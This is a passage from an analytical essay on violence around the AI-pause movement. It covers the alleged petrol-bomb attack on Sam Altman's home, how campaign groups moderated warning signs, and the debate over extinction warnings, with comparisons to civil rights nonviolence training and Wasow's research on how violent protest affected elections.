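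On the other hand, civil disobedience did not keep Kirchner peaceful. He had been free to blockade offices with Stop AI since 2024, yet he reportedly decided that it was too late for nonviolence. This suggests that permission to break the law is not a reliable outlet for such people. He also clashed with his colleagues over money and the group's message, and he could have had the same quarrel inside PauseAI. Reichstadter and Kaufmyn used the same tactics and are not known to have hurt anyone, so lawbreaking does not seem to lead inevitably to violence either. Three people are too few to show whether allowing civil disobedience makes violence more or less likely.

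An example with invented figures shows when a ban would reduce harm overall. Suppose a movement has 1,000 members, 20 of whom are determined to break the law. Each of the 20 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing serious harm in a given year, and each of the other 980 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected number of harmful acts per year is then 0.02 from the 20 and about 0.1 from the others. If a ban drives the 20 into a group where their risk triples, the expected number rises by 0.04 a year. The ban then reduces harm overall only if it also prevents more than about two-fifths of the harm the other 980 would have done. If the risk among the 20 rises by only half, the ban has to prevent only about a tenth of that harm.

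Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. PauseAI's ban is still reasonable, because a mass campaign that accepts hundreds of strangers cannot supervise blockades safely, and most of its supporters never agreed to risk arrest. People who leave because of the ban need a group that permits civil disobedience but is just as strict about violence. Stop AI has tried to be that group, and in November 2025 its members reported their own founder.

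PauseAI US could reduce the drawbacks of its ban without relaxing it. It has good reasons to refuse joint protests with Stop AI, but those reasons don't apply to warnings about dangerous people. Organisers from both groups could agree in advance whom to call when a member or former member assaults someone or starts talking about weapons.

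## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the dispute over warnings of extinction

About five months after the alert over Kirchner, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan who had posted in the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI. He had no role in either group and had never attended a PauseAI event, so nobody had asked him to sign its rules for protesters. The case started a public argument about whether people who warn of extinction share responsibility when one of their listeners commits violence.

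### What prosecutors allege

Most of the detail comes from *Criminal Complaint* (2026), a sworn statement by Villalobos, an FBI agent. Moreno-Gama allegedly travelled to San Francisco and, shortly after 3:30 am on 10 April 2026, threw a lit petrol bomb at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. The bomb set fire to the top of a gate. At about 5 am he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was injured. The complaint does not name the victims, but Altman and OpenAI both confirmed they were the targets, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

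Police found a three-part document on Moreno-Gama. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" if he was going to urge others to kill. He also listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to run, oversee or invest in AI companies. The second part was about "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived, saying that Moreno-Gama would take his survival as a divine sign that Altman should redeem himself. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version of the document to people at his former college that day.

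An affidavit of this kind includes only what the FBI needs to justify an arrest, and the defence had no part in writing it. If the document is genuine, though, fear of AI was at least part of the motive. The case is therefore much more closely connected to AI safety than the killings linked to the Zizians, whose victims had nothing to do with AI.

Two shootings that month are easy to confuse with this attack. In the Indianapolis shooting three days earlier, someone left a note reading "no data centers" at the home of councilman Ron Gibson, as Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*. A data centre had just won approval in Gibson's district. Two days after the petrol bomb, police arrested two people for negligently firing a gun near Altman's home. OpenAI said that incident had no connection to Altman, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*.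 Counting all three incidents as violence by people worried about extinction would raise the total from one to three.

### The defence and the state of the case

Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with fire or explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possessing an unregistered firearm. The firearm charge refers to the petrol bomb, because American law classes incendiary devices as firearms. California has charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home*.

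His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been having an acute mental health crisis (Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). She also said he was autistic and accused prosecutors of exploiting his illness to win a billionaire's support. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins replied that she would have brought the same case whoever the victim was. The defendant's parents said that he had never harmed anyone, that his mental health problems had begun recently, and that they had been trying to find him effective treatment.

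The FBI considers the attack planned and targeted, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). That may be compatible with Ward's account, since someone with severe delusions can still buy a ticket and write a letter. But a conviction for attempted murder requires proof that the defendant intended to kill, so the dispute about his state of mind could decide the most serious charges.

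He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Rodriguez, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026), and the judge agreed to a mental health evaluation. By the time of a hearing in July, he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of going to trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyers were not pursuing diversion for now. Ward now said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. At the July hearing, the latest with a known result, the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to test whether the evidence justified a trial.

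Whether he acted alone is also uncertain. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf two days before the attack. Hotel staff later found a gun in a room registered to him. The caller may have known nothing about any plan, but if he had help, it would be inaccurate to describe the attack as the work of one isolated and sick young man.

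### What the moderators could have known

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat service, about two years before the attack, when he was around 18. He posted 34 messages there, fewer than two a month. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none explicitly called for violence, but that moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. The group did not identify the message.

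The suspect used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. His tone hardened, and in December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

Some months before the attack, he also joined Stop AI's public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says someone gave him a firm yes and he never posted there again. In a separate exchange with the hosts of *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI, he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

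The warning signs were scattered among people who had no reason to talk to each other.

| Who could see it | What they could see | When |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's moderators | 34 messages, including an ambiguous one and the "midnight" message | Over about two years |
| Stop AI's moderators | The question about speaking about violence | Some months before the attack |
| Podcast hosts | The remark about "Luigi-ing" executives | Before the attack |
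| His parents | Mental health problems | Recently, by their account |
| People at his former college | A version of the document | The day of the attack |

Thousands of peaceful campaigners have written something like the "midnight" message that now looks sinister, and campaign groups exist to urge people to act. If one forum member in 10,000 were planning an attack, and such people were five times as likely as others to write a message like this, someone who wrote one would still have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being an attacker.

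The question to Stop AI was more unusual. It could have come from a newcomer checking the rules, a critic testing whether the group tolerated extremists, or someone who wanted to argue against violence. If people planning an attack were 100 times as likely as others to ask it, the chance that the person asking was planning one would rise to about 1%. That is too low to justify accusing anyone, and the police could have done little with it, but it is high enough to justify privately asking him why he wanted to know. He received a correct answer, and the conversation ended there.

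No one is known to have seen both the question and the podcast remark before the attack, but someone who had could have inferred much more. If attackers were also 50 times as likely as others to talk approvingly about killing executives, a person who showed both signs would have about a one in three chance of being an attacker. The true figure would be lower because the signs are not independent. A harmless person with a morbid interest in political violence might well say both things. Even so, a moderator who knew about both would have had good reason to seek advice from the police or a threat assessment specialist.

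The groups could have shared information, but that would have been difficult. People use different names on different forums, and a moderator who sent every odd question to other organisations would expose many innocent people to suspicion. Sharing would work best if it were limited to statements about hurting people.

### Does a ban on violent talk remove a warning sign?

A ban stops members from encouraging each other and shows newcomers that the group would not admire an attacker. It also protects readers who never post. Moderators see only the people who write, but an unstable person may read a forum for years without posting, and a long discussion of whether to kill executives could affect that person more than it affects the people arguing.

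The disadvantage is that people learn what to hide. Moreno-Gama asked about the rule, learned that it was strict and left. He may have raised the subject somewhere nobody objected to it, or kept it to himself. Either way, Stop AI lost its chance to learn what he was thinking.

Whether that loss matters depends on what moderators would have done with the information. Suppose that 60% of the dangerous people on a forum would talk openly about violence without a ban, that only 20% would with one, and that moderators can stop a quarter of those who talk from attacking. Moderators then prevent 15% of attacks without a ban and 5% with one. The ban still reduces the total number of attacks if allowing open talk would make the number of dangerous people at least 12% higher. But if moderators only delete messages and never follow them up, they prevent hardly any attacks with or without a ban, so the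 ban barely reduces the number they prevent.

So a group should probably keep the ban but treat a breach as a reason to find out more. A moderator can hide a violent post from other members, save a copy, and write privately to its author. If the author seems desperate, the moderator can suggest where to find help. If they name a target or mention a weapon, the moderator should call the police.

PauseAI's handling of Moreno-Gama's messages after the attack shows why saving a copy matters. The group banned him when the news broke, which could protect its reputation but was too late to protect anyone's safety. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does when it bans someone, but colleagues stopped the deletion once they realised that investigators might need the messages.

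It is unclear how much moderation has changed since then. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* now requires Discord moderators to pass concerns to the designated safeguarding contact, who must keep a confidential record of what the person said and how the group responded, and must consider whether to involve the police. A procedure like this would have required someone to decide whether the ambiguous message called for more than a warning. But the protocol is undated, so it may be older than the attack. It also requires the prompt removal of content that poses a safeguarding risk, and PauseAI could improve it by telling moderators to save a copy first.

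Too much reporting would also do harm. People who are terrified of AI sometimes say alarming things because they want someone to talk to them. If they expect a visit from the police, they will stop saying those things to anyone who might help. If one in 200 people on a forum of 10,000 said something worrying each year, there would be 50 cases, or about one a week. A few trained volunteers could handle that many by talking to people, but if all 50 were reported to the police, most of those reported would be unhappy and harmless.

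### The case that warnings have consequences

The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Fortune that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers, though she does not accuse campaigners of calling for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Holly Elmore urges activists to understand how little time may be left before extinction, and said Elmore was "never advocating violence, but is raising the stakes about doom". Weiss-Blatt also thinks the alert over Kirchner should have warned the movement what might happen, and asks how long the people spreading panic can avoid responsibility for its effect on the most vulnerable.

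The argument is strongest when it is about audience size. A message that harms one listener in a million will harm ten people if it reaches ten million. Although a speaker cannot identify those ten, a very large audience probably includes some people who are severely ill, lonely or looking for a reason to die, and the speaker can know this. Most people accept that this creates some duty of care in other fields. Newspapers, for example, follow guidelines on reporting suicide because a few readers may imitate what they read. The duty would apply even if the warning were entirely true.

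After the attack, OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told the San Francisco Standard that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences" once people put them into the world. He added that the company had to make clear how AI would benefit people and their families. OpenAI gains if frightening criticism becomes disreputable, which is a reason to be wary of its judgement about which criticism is irresponsible. But its chief executive had just escaped a petrol bomb, so it also had an honest reason to worry about the consequences of such criticism.

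AI companies have issued the same warning, which complicates Lehane's argument. PauseAI quotes Altman as saying that a mistake with AI could mean "lights out for all of us". If such statements help cause violence, some of the responsibility belongs to people who build the technology. Altman's response to the attack was more careful than Lehane's. Tech Digest's *Man charged with attempted murder after attack on OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Altman called anxiety about AI "justified" and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric".

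### The case for warning people anyway

Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, condemned the attack without exceptions. He wrote that violence is ineffective and would be immoral even if it worked. This answers activists who argue that violence is necessary, since in his view even a danger that large doesn't justify killing. He can also reject a proposed attack without having to show that it would fail.

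Some critics treat campaigners as secret supporters of violence because the campaigners said it would fail without adding that it was wrong. Mowshowitz objected that campaigners stress that violence doesn't work because, he thinks, nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral. That is a fair defence of their sincerity, but someone considering an attack may be among the few who disagree, so campaigners have a practical reason to say both that violence fails and that it is wrong.

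The main case for continuing to warn people is that they can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. A researcher who believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction would be deceiving the public by calling it safe, and the deception could lead to far more deaths than any attack. PauseAI's leaders add that silence would not remove the fear. In their statement, they argued that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Moreno-Gama's case seems to count against this claim, because he had found two such movements and allegedly neither restrained him. However, he never took part in anything PauseAI organised, so his case doesn't really show whether campaigning would have helped him.

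Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI (making AI systems act according to human values), publicly disagreed with Lehane. He wrote that the company should earn trust by being honest about risks, and that lumping critics together as "doomers" and suggesting they keep quiet was bad for public debate. Many people took this as a revolt inside OpenAI, but Wolfe softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks. According to Duffy, he concluded that Lehane both wanted honest communication and accepted that people had legitimate reasons to question AI. They may still disagree about emphasis, but neither defended the attack or asked for a ban on warnings.

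Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Weiss-Blatt named as an example, has written about violence for many years. His 2008 essays on ethical injunctions ruled out killing for the greater good. Critics more often cite his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*. In it, he called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems and wrote that governments should be willing to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that violated the ban.

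The two positions are consistent. Yudkowsky wants states to uphold a treaty, by force if necessary, and most people accept that governments may do things that private citizens may not. A government can also negotiate first, and its citizens can remove it from office. But Yudkowsky also writes in the article that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs, and a disturbed reader might remember the danger he accepts and forget that he wants states to do the enforcing. Anyone who calls for military enforcement should therefore say, in the same place, that private citizens must not attempt it.

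Mowshowitz suggested more specific limits. He wants people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, and to stop describing violence as the inevitable result of failing to stop the companies. He asks this even of people who think such statements are accurate.

This list leaves out the most frightening statement, that everyone may die, which Mowshowitz repeats in the same post. A plausible reason is that a warning about extinction gives people a motive to act without specifying an action. Calling a named executive a mass murderer also gives them a target, and calling violence inevitable makes it seem normal. The document that Moreno-Gama allegedly carried contained a list of names and addresses as well as an argument about extinction. Nobody has tested whether accusations against individuals are more dangerous than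 general warnings, but campaigners lose very little by dropping the accusations.

PauseAI goes further in *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, written after the attack. It rejects personal attacks as unethical and says it does not consider its members "doomers", because it thinks a pause is entirely achievable. Offering hope is probably a useful precaution, because someone who believes that extinction is close has fewer reasons to stay peaceful if they also believe that nothing lawful can prevent it.

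### What research on radicalisation can show

Research on anti-technology extremism mostly concerns people whose aims differ from those of AI safety campaigners. The best-known of these extremists is Theodore Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", who argued that industrial society was beyond human control and that people were unsuited to living in it. Mauro Lubrano, who distinguishes campaigners for regulation from groups that want to destroy technology, has found similar ideas among some anarchists, violent environmentalists and eco-fascists. They see technology as one giant machine whose parts all depend on each other, so they think regulating a single part is pointless and want to dismantle the whole.

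PauseAI's demand for a halt to the most powerful AI systems does not fit that description, because it would leave nearly all existing technology in place. The document Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote does not fit it neatly either. It discusses extinction and AI executives, which suggests a narrower grievance than Kaczynski's, although his alias may reflect a wider hostility to intelligent machines.

Jordyn Abrams wrote *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), which studies how extremists use the internet. The essay distinguishes movements whose whole purpose is to destroy a technology from older extremist movements that add hostility to technology to their other beliefs. Abrams argues that in both cases, social media posts may lead to violence or let other violent groups exploit people's anger about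 AI.

Abrams supports this with selected examples, which can show that such a path exists and may help moderators recognise the language extremists use. But the examples can't show how often people follow the path, because an essay about posts and attacks leaves out the people who read the same posts and did nothing violent. Even if every attacker had read a particular forum, it might also have had a million readers who attacked no one.

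Abrams also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This is more informative because it covers ordinary people as well as extremists. But the fear may not cause the support. People who distrust every institution might both fear technology and approve of violence, or people who already favor violent solutions might be more receptive to frightening claims. Supporting violence in a survey is also very different from committing it.

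An experiment could not settle whether warnings of extinction make attacks more likely. Suppose that one person in a million would commit an attack in a given year, and that hearing the warnings doubled the risk. To have a good chance of detecting this, researchers would need to follow about 23 million people who heard the warnings and 23 million who didn't for a year, during which about 70 attacks would occur. No ethics committee would approve the study, and no country has enough people isolated from the warnings to form the second group.

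Smaller experiments could still be useful. Researchers could show volunteers different versions of a warning, one of which condemned violence and described lawful ways to help, then ask whether they approved of attacking AI companies. They could test in the same way whether calling executives murderers increased approval. Campaigners could use the results to decide which wording to avoid, although the experiments would not measure attacks directly.

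Moreno-Gama's history fits several explanations. His posts became more urgent over the two years he spent on PauseAI's server, which could mean the discussion there radicalised him. But psychotic illness often begins at about his age, and delusions commonly centre on something the person already cares about. Mowshowitz concedes that nobody knows how far PauseAI's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama and how far fears he already had drew him to the server. Evidence at a trial, particularly medical evidence and his private messages, may help to distinguish between these explanations.

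Part of the inspiration also seems to have come from outside AI safety. The phrase "Luigi-ing" refers to a killing over health insurance, and some people on social media praised both accused men as heroes. Mowshowitz was most alarmed by Instagram comments from the general public that cheered the attack for reasons unrelated to extinction. He notes that threats against American public figures have increased across the political spectrum, which warnings about AI cannot explain. AI safety may have given Moreno-Gama a cause while other people were making assassination look admirable.

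### How campaigners and companies responded

Both groups quickly condemned the attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been a member. Stop AI also said it had removed its two founders in 2025 after they made "provocative statements regarding violence". Elmore was on her way to a peaceful demonstration in Washington when reporters began asking her about the attack, and she complained of being "smeared" with a connection to it. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said some members had become anxious about being associated with the attack.

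PauseAI described its link to Moreno-Gama in unusual detail. It gave the number of his messages and admitted that it had warned him and started deleting what he wrote. This made its disavowal more believable than a simple denial, since journalists could have discovered most of these facts themselves. Its claim that he was "a lone individual" was less convincing, because police were still looking for a possible helper two months later.

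The attack did not stop the movement from growing. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled that summer, and its British branch held its large march in November. The movement might have grown faster without the attack, but news about AI seems to have affected recruitment much more. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that the movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised its radical fringe. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI was more worried. He thought there could be further violence and that "much darker movements" might appear, and said his group would respond with more peaceful and lawful campaigning.

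Lubrano advised companies and governments to engage with critics of AI instead of dismissing them as enemies of technology. He told Fortune that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, had objected to how employers introduced machinery and turned to violence after nobody listened. Companies and governments should keep listening to peaceful campaigners after an attack, though the attack does not entitle the attacker to a hearing.

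AI companies also have to protect their staff. Long before the attack on Altman, OpenAI had encouraged employees to take off their badges outside the office, and in November 2025 it sent them photographs of Kirchner. Both were reasonable precautions. Monitoring everyone who campaigns against AI would be much harder to justify. It would mostly collect information about harmless people, for the same reason that screening does, and it could weaken one of the few warning systems known to have worked. Stop AI's members called company security teams about their own founder because they thought those teams would use the information to keep people safe. Activists would be less likely to make such calls if they believed the teams were monitoring them.

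## Training and discipline in the US civil rights movement

Campaigners against AI have seldom had to stay calm while being hit. The American civil rights movement recruited people for protests at which they expected beatings and arrest. In the early 1960s most of its demonstrators did not fight back, and in Nashville, Tennessee, organisers spent months preparing demonstrators. But by 1966 members of the movement's main student organisation no longer agreed on nonviolence.

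### Who came to the Nashville workshops

James Lawson, a young minister from Ohio, had spent two years in India studying Gandhi's methods. In February 1957 he met Martin Luther King Jr., who told him the southern movement had nobody with his knowledge of nonviolence and urged him to come at once. *The Making of a Movement* (Cornfield, Coley and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lawson chose Nashville partly because it had several Black colleges and he expected its segregation to be milder than Atlanta's.

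Most people at James Lawson's earliest workshops were Black adults, according to Clark and Coy (2015). In 1959 women in the group described taking small children shopping in stores that accepted their money but wouldn't let them sit down for a cup of coffee. The group decided to desegregate downtown Nashville, and Lawson proposed sit-ins, in which Black customers would take seats at a whites-only lunch counter and ask for service.

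The adults then looked for college students, who were free on weekdays and had no jobs to lose. They decided not to recruit in high schools. Students didn't have to believe in nonviolence to attend the workshops. Marion Barry, a graduate student who became one of the leaders, had never heard of it and said years later, "I'm not a pacifist" (Southern Exposure's *The Nashville Sit-ins*). Curtis Murphy, who heard about the workshops from his roommate, was sceptical at first. By admitting doubters, Lawson could train people who might otherwise have hit back.

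### Rehearsing abuse

In autumn 1959, a small group of students met every Tuesday evening in a Methodist church near Fisk University. One of them, John Lewis, recalled in an interview published by the University of Virginia that James Lawson taught them about the world's great religions, Gandhi's campaigns and the role of civil disobedience. Lawson described the practical training in a 1985 interview, the Civil Rights Movement Archive's *Rev. James Lawson*. He gave participants experiments in nonviolence to try in their own lives and staged confrontations.

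In role-playing exercises, some students played a white mob and others played demonstrators. The mob might slap a demonstrator or knock them down, and the group would then work through how to respond. This let people find out among friends whether they lashed out when hit, and gave them a practised response for when they would be most frightened.

When some students asked whether they had a right to defend themselves, Lawson answered that everyone believes in self-defence and that the question was which tools worked best. He put staying calm first, because a calm person can still see several options, though he never promised that any of them would prevent a beating.

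The students next practised in real restaurants. Groups of about four sat down, asked for service, talked to customers and staff about segregation, and asked to see the manager. Lawson did not want any arrests at this stage. Angeline Butler, then a Fisk student, recalled in WSLS's *Nashville civil rights veterans see hope for future* (2021) that they left when staff asked them to, then went back to the church to discuss what had happened. Through these visits, the students learned what a sit-in felt like and the organisers found out how each restaurant would react.

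### Written rules and the first violent day

The full-scale sit-ins began on 13 February 1960 and soon attracted people who had not attended the workshops. So Lewis and another student, Bernard Lafayette, wrote ten rules of conduct, according to Historical Marker Database's *10 Rules of Conduct for Civil Rights Sit-Ins*. Tennessee Encyclopedia's *Sit-ins, Nashville* adds that the students wrote them in response to harassment by white people at a drugstore.

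Teach TN History lists most of the rules for demonstrators. They had to sit straight, face the counter and be friendly. They could not strike back, curse, laugh out loud or leave their seats without their leader's permission. They had to report serious injuries to the leader and refer anyone with questions to the leader. They also could not block entrances or aisles, a rule that would have forbidden Stop AI's blockades.

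Nearly all the rules concerned behaviour a leader could see, such as whether someone was facing the counter, rather than inner attitudes such as love for one's enemies. The rules also left a frightened newcomer very little to decide alone.

Police protected the sit-ins for the first two weeks. Before the sit-in planned for Saturday 27 February, Lawson talked to the police chief and became convinced there would be violence and arrests. He said that everyone who went had to be prepared for both, and that the organisers recruited people who realistically understood this. So the strictest screening came just before the most dangerous protest, when the core group had already trained for months.

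That morning the organisers handed out copies of the rules. At the lunch counters white attackers hit students, pulled them over the counters and put out cigarettes on them. Police arrested 81 demonstrators and none of the attackers, according to the State of Tennessee's *Commemorating Nashville’s African American Community of the 1960s*. White sympathisers had quietly observed the sit-ins from the start so that the students would have witnesses in court.

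Early one morning, midway through the campaign, someone bombed the home of Alexander Looby, the students' chief lawyer. The organisers met immediately and called a march for that day. Several thousand people walked to city hall, where the mayor, when asked, said that merchants should serve everyone. Lawson explained that the organisers wanted to use people's anger to strengthen the movement. The march gave angry supporters something to do within hours, alongside people who had practised restraint.

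### How far training explains the discipline

*Preparation Pathways and Movement Participation*, a study of Nashville participants, found that workshop training and earlier experience of nonviolent protest both helped explain committed, high-risk activism. The effect of training is hard to separate from that of selection, because students who attended workshops every week throughout the autumn were probably patient to begin with, and later interviews were mostly with people who stayed.

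Training of this kind is also slow. If one workshop takes 20 people, the 681 who signed up with PauseAI in one week of 2026 would have filled 34 workshops. Nashville's students partly solved this problem by becoming trainers. *How Movements (Sometimes) Move* (Isaac, Cornfield and Dickerson, 2024) compares them to soldiers sent out from a base, and traces how they taught, organised and demonstrated in other campaigns across the South. Written rules can reach a new city in a day, but the students could also show people how to follow them.

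### The Birmingham commitment card

In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, volunteers signed a card that pledged "my person and my body" to the nonviolent movement and listed ten commandments. Claremont McKenna College reproduces part of the text from King's book *Why We Can't Wait*. Volunteers promised to meditate daily on the life of Jesus and to remember that the movement sought justice and reconciliation, not victory. Vineyard USA's *Ten Commandments*, a church's adaptation of the card, includes the two promises that probably mattered most during a march, which were to refrain from violence "of fist, tongue, or heart" and to follow the directions of the movement and of the demonstration's captain. PauseAI US's signed agreement covers violence and lawbreaking, but the Birmingham card also specified whom to obey if something went wrong.

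Bhamwiki's *Nonviolence pledge* shows that the card also asked what else volunteers could do, such as driving, cooking, typing or answering the telephone. King wrote in his book that organisers did not let people march if they failed their tests, and found them this kind of work instead. Someone who admitted to a bad temper would therefore be kept out of the march but could still help the movement, which made it easier to be honest.

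A signed promise has no effect on people who never signed it. In July 1962, some people in a crowd in Albany, Georgia, threw bricks, bottles and rocks at police officers who were deliberately holding back. The political scientist Omar Wasow recounts in *Agenda Seeding* (2020) that King and other leaders then called off further protests and declared a day of penance. The campaign must have lost some momentum, but the decision showed supporters that their leaders meant what they said about violence.

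### How agreement on nonviolence weakened

The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC) began at a meeting of about 120 student activists in Raleigh, North Carolina, in April 1960. Lawson drafted its statement of purpose, which called nonviolence "the foundation of our purpose", according to SNCC Digital Gateway's *James Lawson*. The students elected Barry chairman, although he was not a pacifist.

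SNCC's members disagreed from the start about why they were nonviolent. Lewis felt he had joined a holy crusade. Others saw nonviolence as a method that seemed to work. Lawson used to debate the subject with Stokely Carmichael, sometimes in jail, and remembered Carmichael saying he took part only because he thought they could change something now. People who support nonviolence for that reason may give it up when it stops getting results.

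Results came slowly in the rural Deep South, where SNCC began helping Black people register to vote in 1961. White attackers beat and shot at SNCC workers. In September 1961 a Mississippi state legislator shot and killed Herbert Lee, a farmer who had helped with the registration effort. The legislator never stood trial. The federal government encouraged voter registration, but usually said that protecting the workers was up to local police, some of whom belonged to the Ku Klux Klan.

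In the summer of 1964 SNCC and its allies brought hundreds of volunteers to Mississippi, most of them white students from the North. The volunteers received about a week of training, compared with a whole autumn for Nashville's first students. In June Klansmen murdered three of the campaign's workers with the help of a deputy sheriff. In August the Democratic Party's national convention refused to replace Mississippi's all-white delegation with one the campaign had helped to organise. SNCC's staff grew quickly and argued about how to run the organisation and what part white members should play.

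In May 1966 SNCC's members chose Carmichael to replace Lewis as chairman, and within weeks he was calling for "Black Power". In 1969, under later leaders, the organisation changed the "Nonviolent" in its name to "National".

Too much changed in these years to say how much each cause contributed. Hasty training is unlikely to be the main cause, because some of SNCC's most experienced members also turned away from nonviolence. Carmichael, for example, had gone to prison in Mississippi as a Freedom Rider, one of the activists who challenged segregation on interstate buses. Federal inaction probably mattered more, since nonviolent protesters had counted on someone more powerful to step in.

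King's murder on 4 April 1968 further damaged the case for nonviolence. Kathleen Neal Cleaver, a member of the Black Panther Party, said that even people who still preferred nonviolent change stopped supporting it in public (quoted in Nathan Robinson, *How Should Values Influence Social Science Research?*, 2020).

### The case for armed self-defence

Many people in the movement had never given up the right to shoot back. Lawson's father, a Methodist pastor who founded civil rights groups wherever he worked, had carried a .38 under his coat in Alabama and South Carolina. Robert Williams, a Black veteran and civil rights leader, argued in 1962 that Black people should meet violence with violence in self-defence. Malcolm X said of self-defence, "I don't call it violence", and called it intelligence.

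The argument for armed self-defense was strongest where the police refused to protect Black people or joined the attacks. White southerners took their own right to defend their homes for granted, so it was unfair to expect only the victims of racist violence to give it up. Attackers might also stay away if they expected return fire. A movement could combine armed guards with nonviolent marches. The Deacons for Defense, an armed group founded in Louisiana in 1964, guarded civil rights workers who continued to demonstrate peacefully.

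Lawson's reply was partly practical. Black and white people would have to live together after segregation ended, and killing would make that harder. Guns could also turn a beating into a gunfight and give the police an excuse to attack.

Even if the argument for self-defence is right, it does not justify an attack on an AI company. The Deacons faced particular people who threatened them with immediate violence, and had no reason to shoot once those people left. Someone who attacks an executive at home because of what AI may do in future is not fending off an attacker.

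### What violent protest cost at the ballot box

Wasow estimated how peaceful and violent Black-led protests affected presidential elections. His two main sources were a database drawn from the New York Times Index and a list of violent protests with at least 30 participants and some injury or property damage. More than 750 Black-led protests turned violent in the period he studied. He counted a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles during the two years before an election, and he compared exposed counties with similar unexposed ones. Many of the comparisons used only counties that were at least 90% white, so the results mostly reflected white people's votes.

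| Type of protest and method | Change in the Democratic share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent, matched counties, 1964–72 | Up 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points |
| Violent, matched counties, 1964–72 | Down 2.2 to 5.4 points |
| Violent, April 1968, ordinary comparison | Down 1.6 to 1.8 points |
| Violent, April 1968, using rainfall | Down 5.6 to 7.9 points |

Wasow thinks the news explains the difference, because few voters saw a protest themselves. The word "march" appeared about two and a half times as often in articles about nonviolent protests as in articles about violent ones, while "shot" appeared about three times as often in articles about violent protests. When police attacked peaceful protesters, newspapers still wrote mainly about rights. Violence by protesters got longer articles, closer to the front page, so a campaigner who judged success by publicity could easily conclude that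 violence worked. But Wasow had no county-level records of news coverage, so he couldn't test directly whether the articles changed votes.

### Using rain to separate cause from correlation

Counties near riots may have differed from other counties in ways that also affected their votes. To address this, Wasow studied the 137 violent protests that followed King's murder and used rainfall as an "instrumental variable", meaning something that affects the result only by changing the suspected cause. Rain keeps people at home, and where it fell that week was outside anyone's control.

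Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of dry counties were near a riot but only 40% of rainy ones, and that the Democratic vote share was 1.2 points lower in the dry counties. If rain affected the vote only by preventing riots, the 20-point difference in exposure to riots must account for all 1.2 points. Being near a riot would then lower the Democratic share by 1.2 ÷ 0.2, or 6 points.

Wasow checked the method with rainfall from earlier and later in April, when there were few or no riots, and found no clear relationship with the November vote. He then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the riots, assuming that they had lowered the Democratic vote share by about two percentage points in nearby counties. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who had lost to Richard Nixon, won about 75% of the simulations. In the most common result, he got 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed.

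### Criticisms of the study

The calculation goes wrong if rain affects votes in any way other than through the riots. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* lists 194 potential ways, found in a search of 289 studies, which Mellon considers strong evidence against all research that uses weather like this. Even a small effect would change the estimate. In the invented example, if dry weather took 0.4 points off the Democratic vote for some other reason, the riots would account for only 0.8 points, and their estimated effect would fall from 6 points to 4. Wasow's checks make a general effect of April weather less likely, but can't exclude an effect specific to that week. For example, rain may also have kept people away from peaceful memorials for King.

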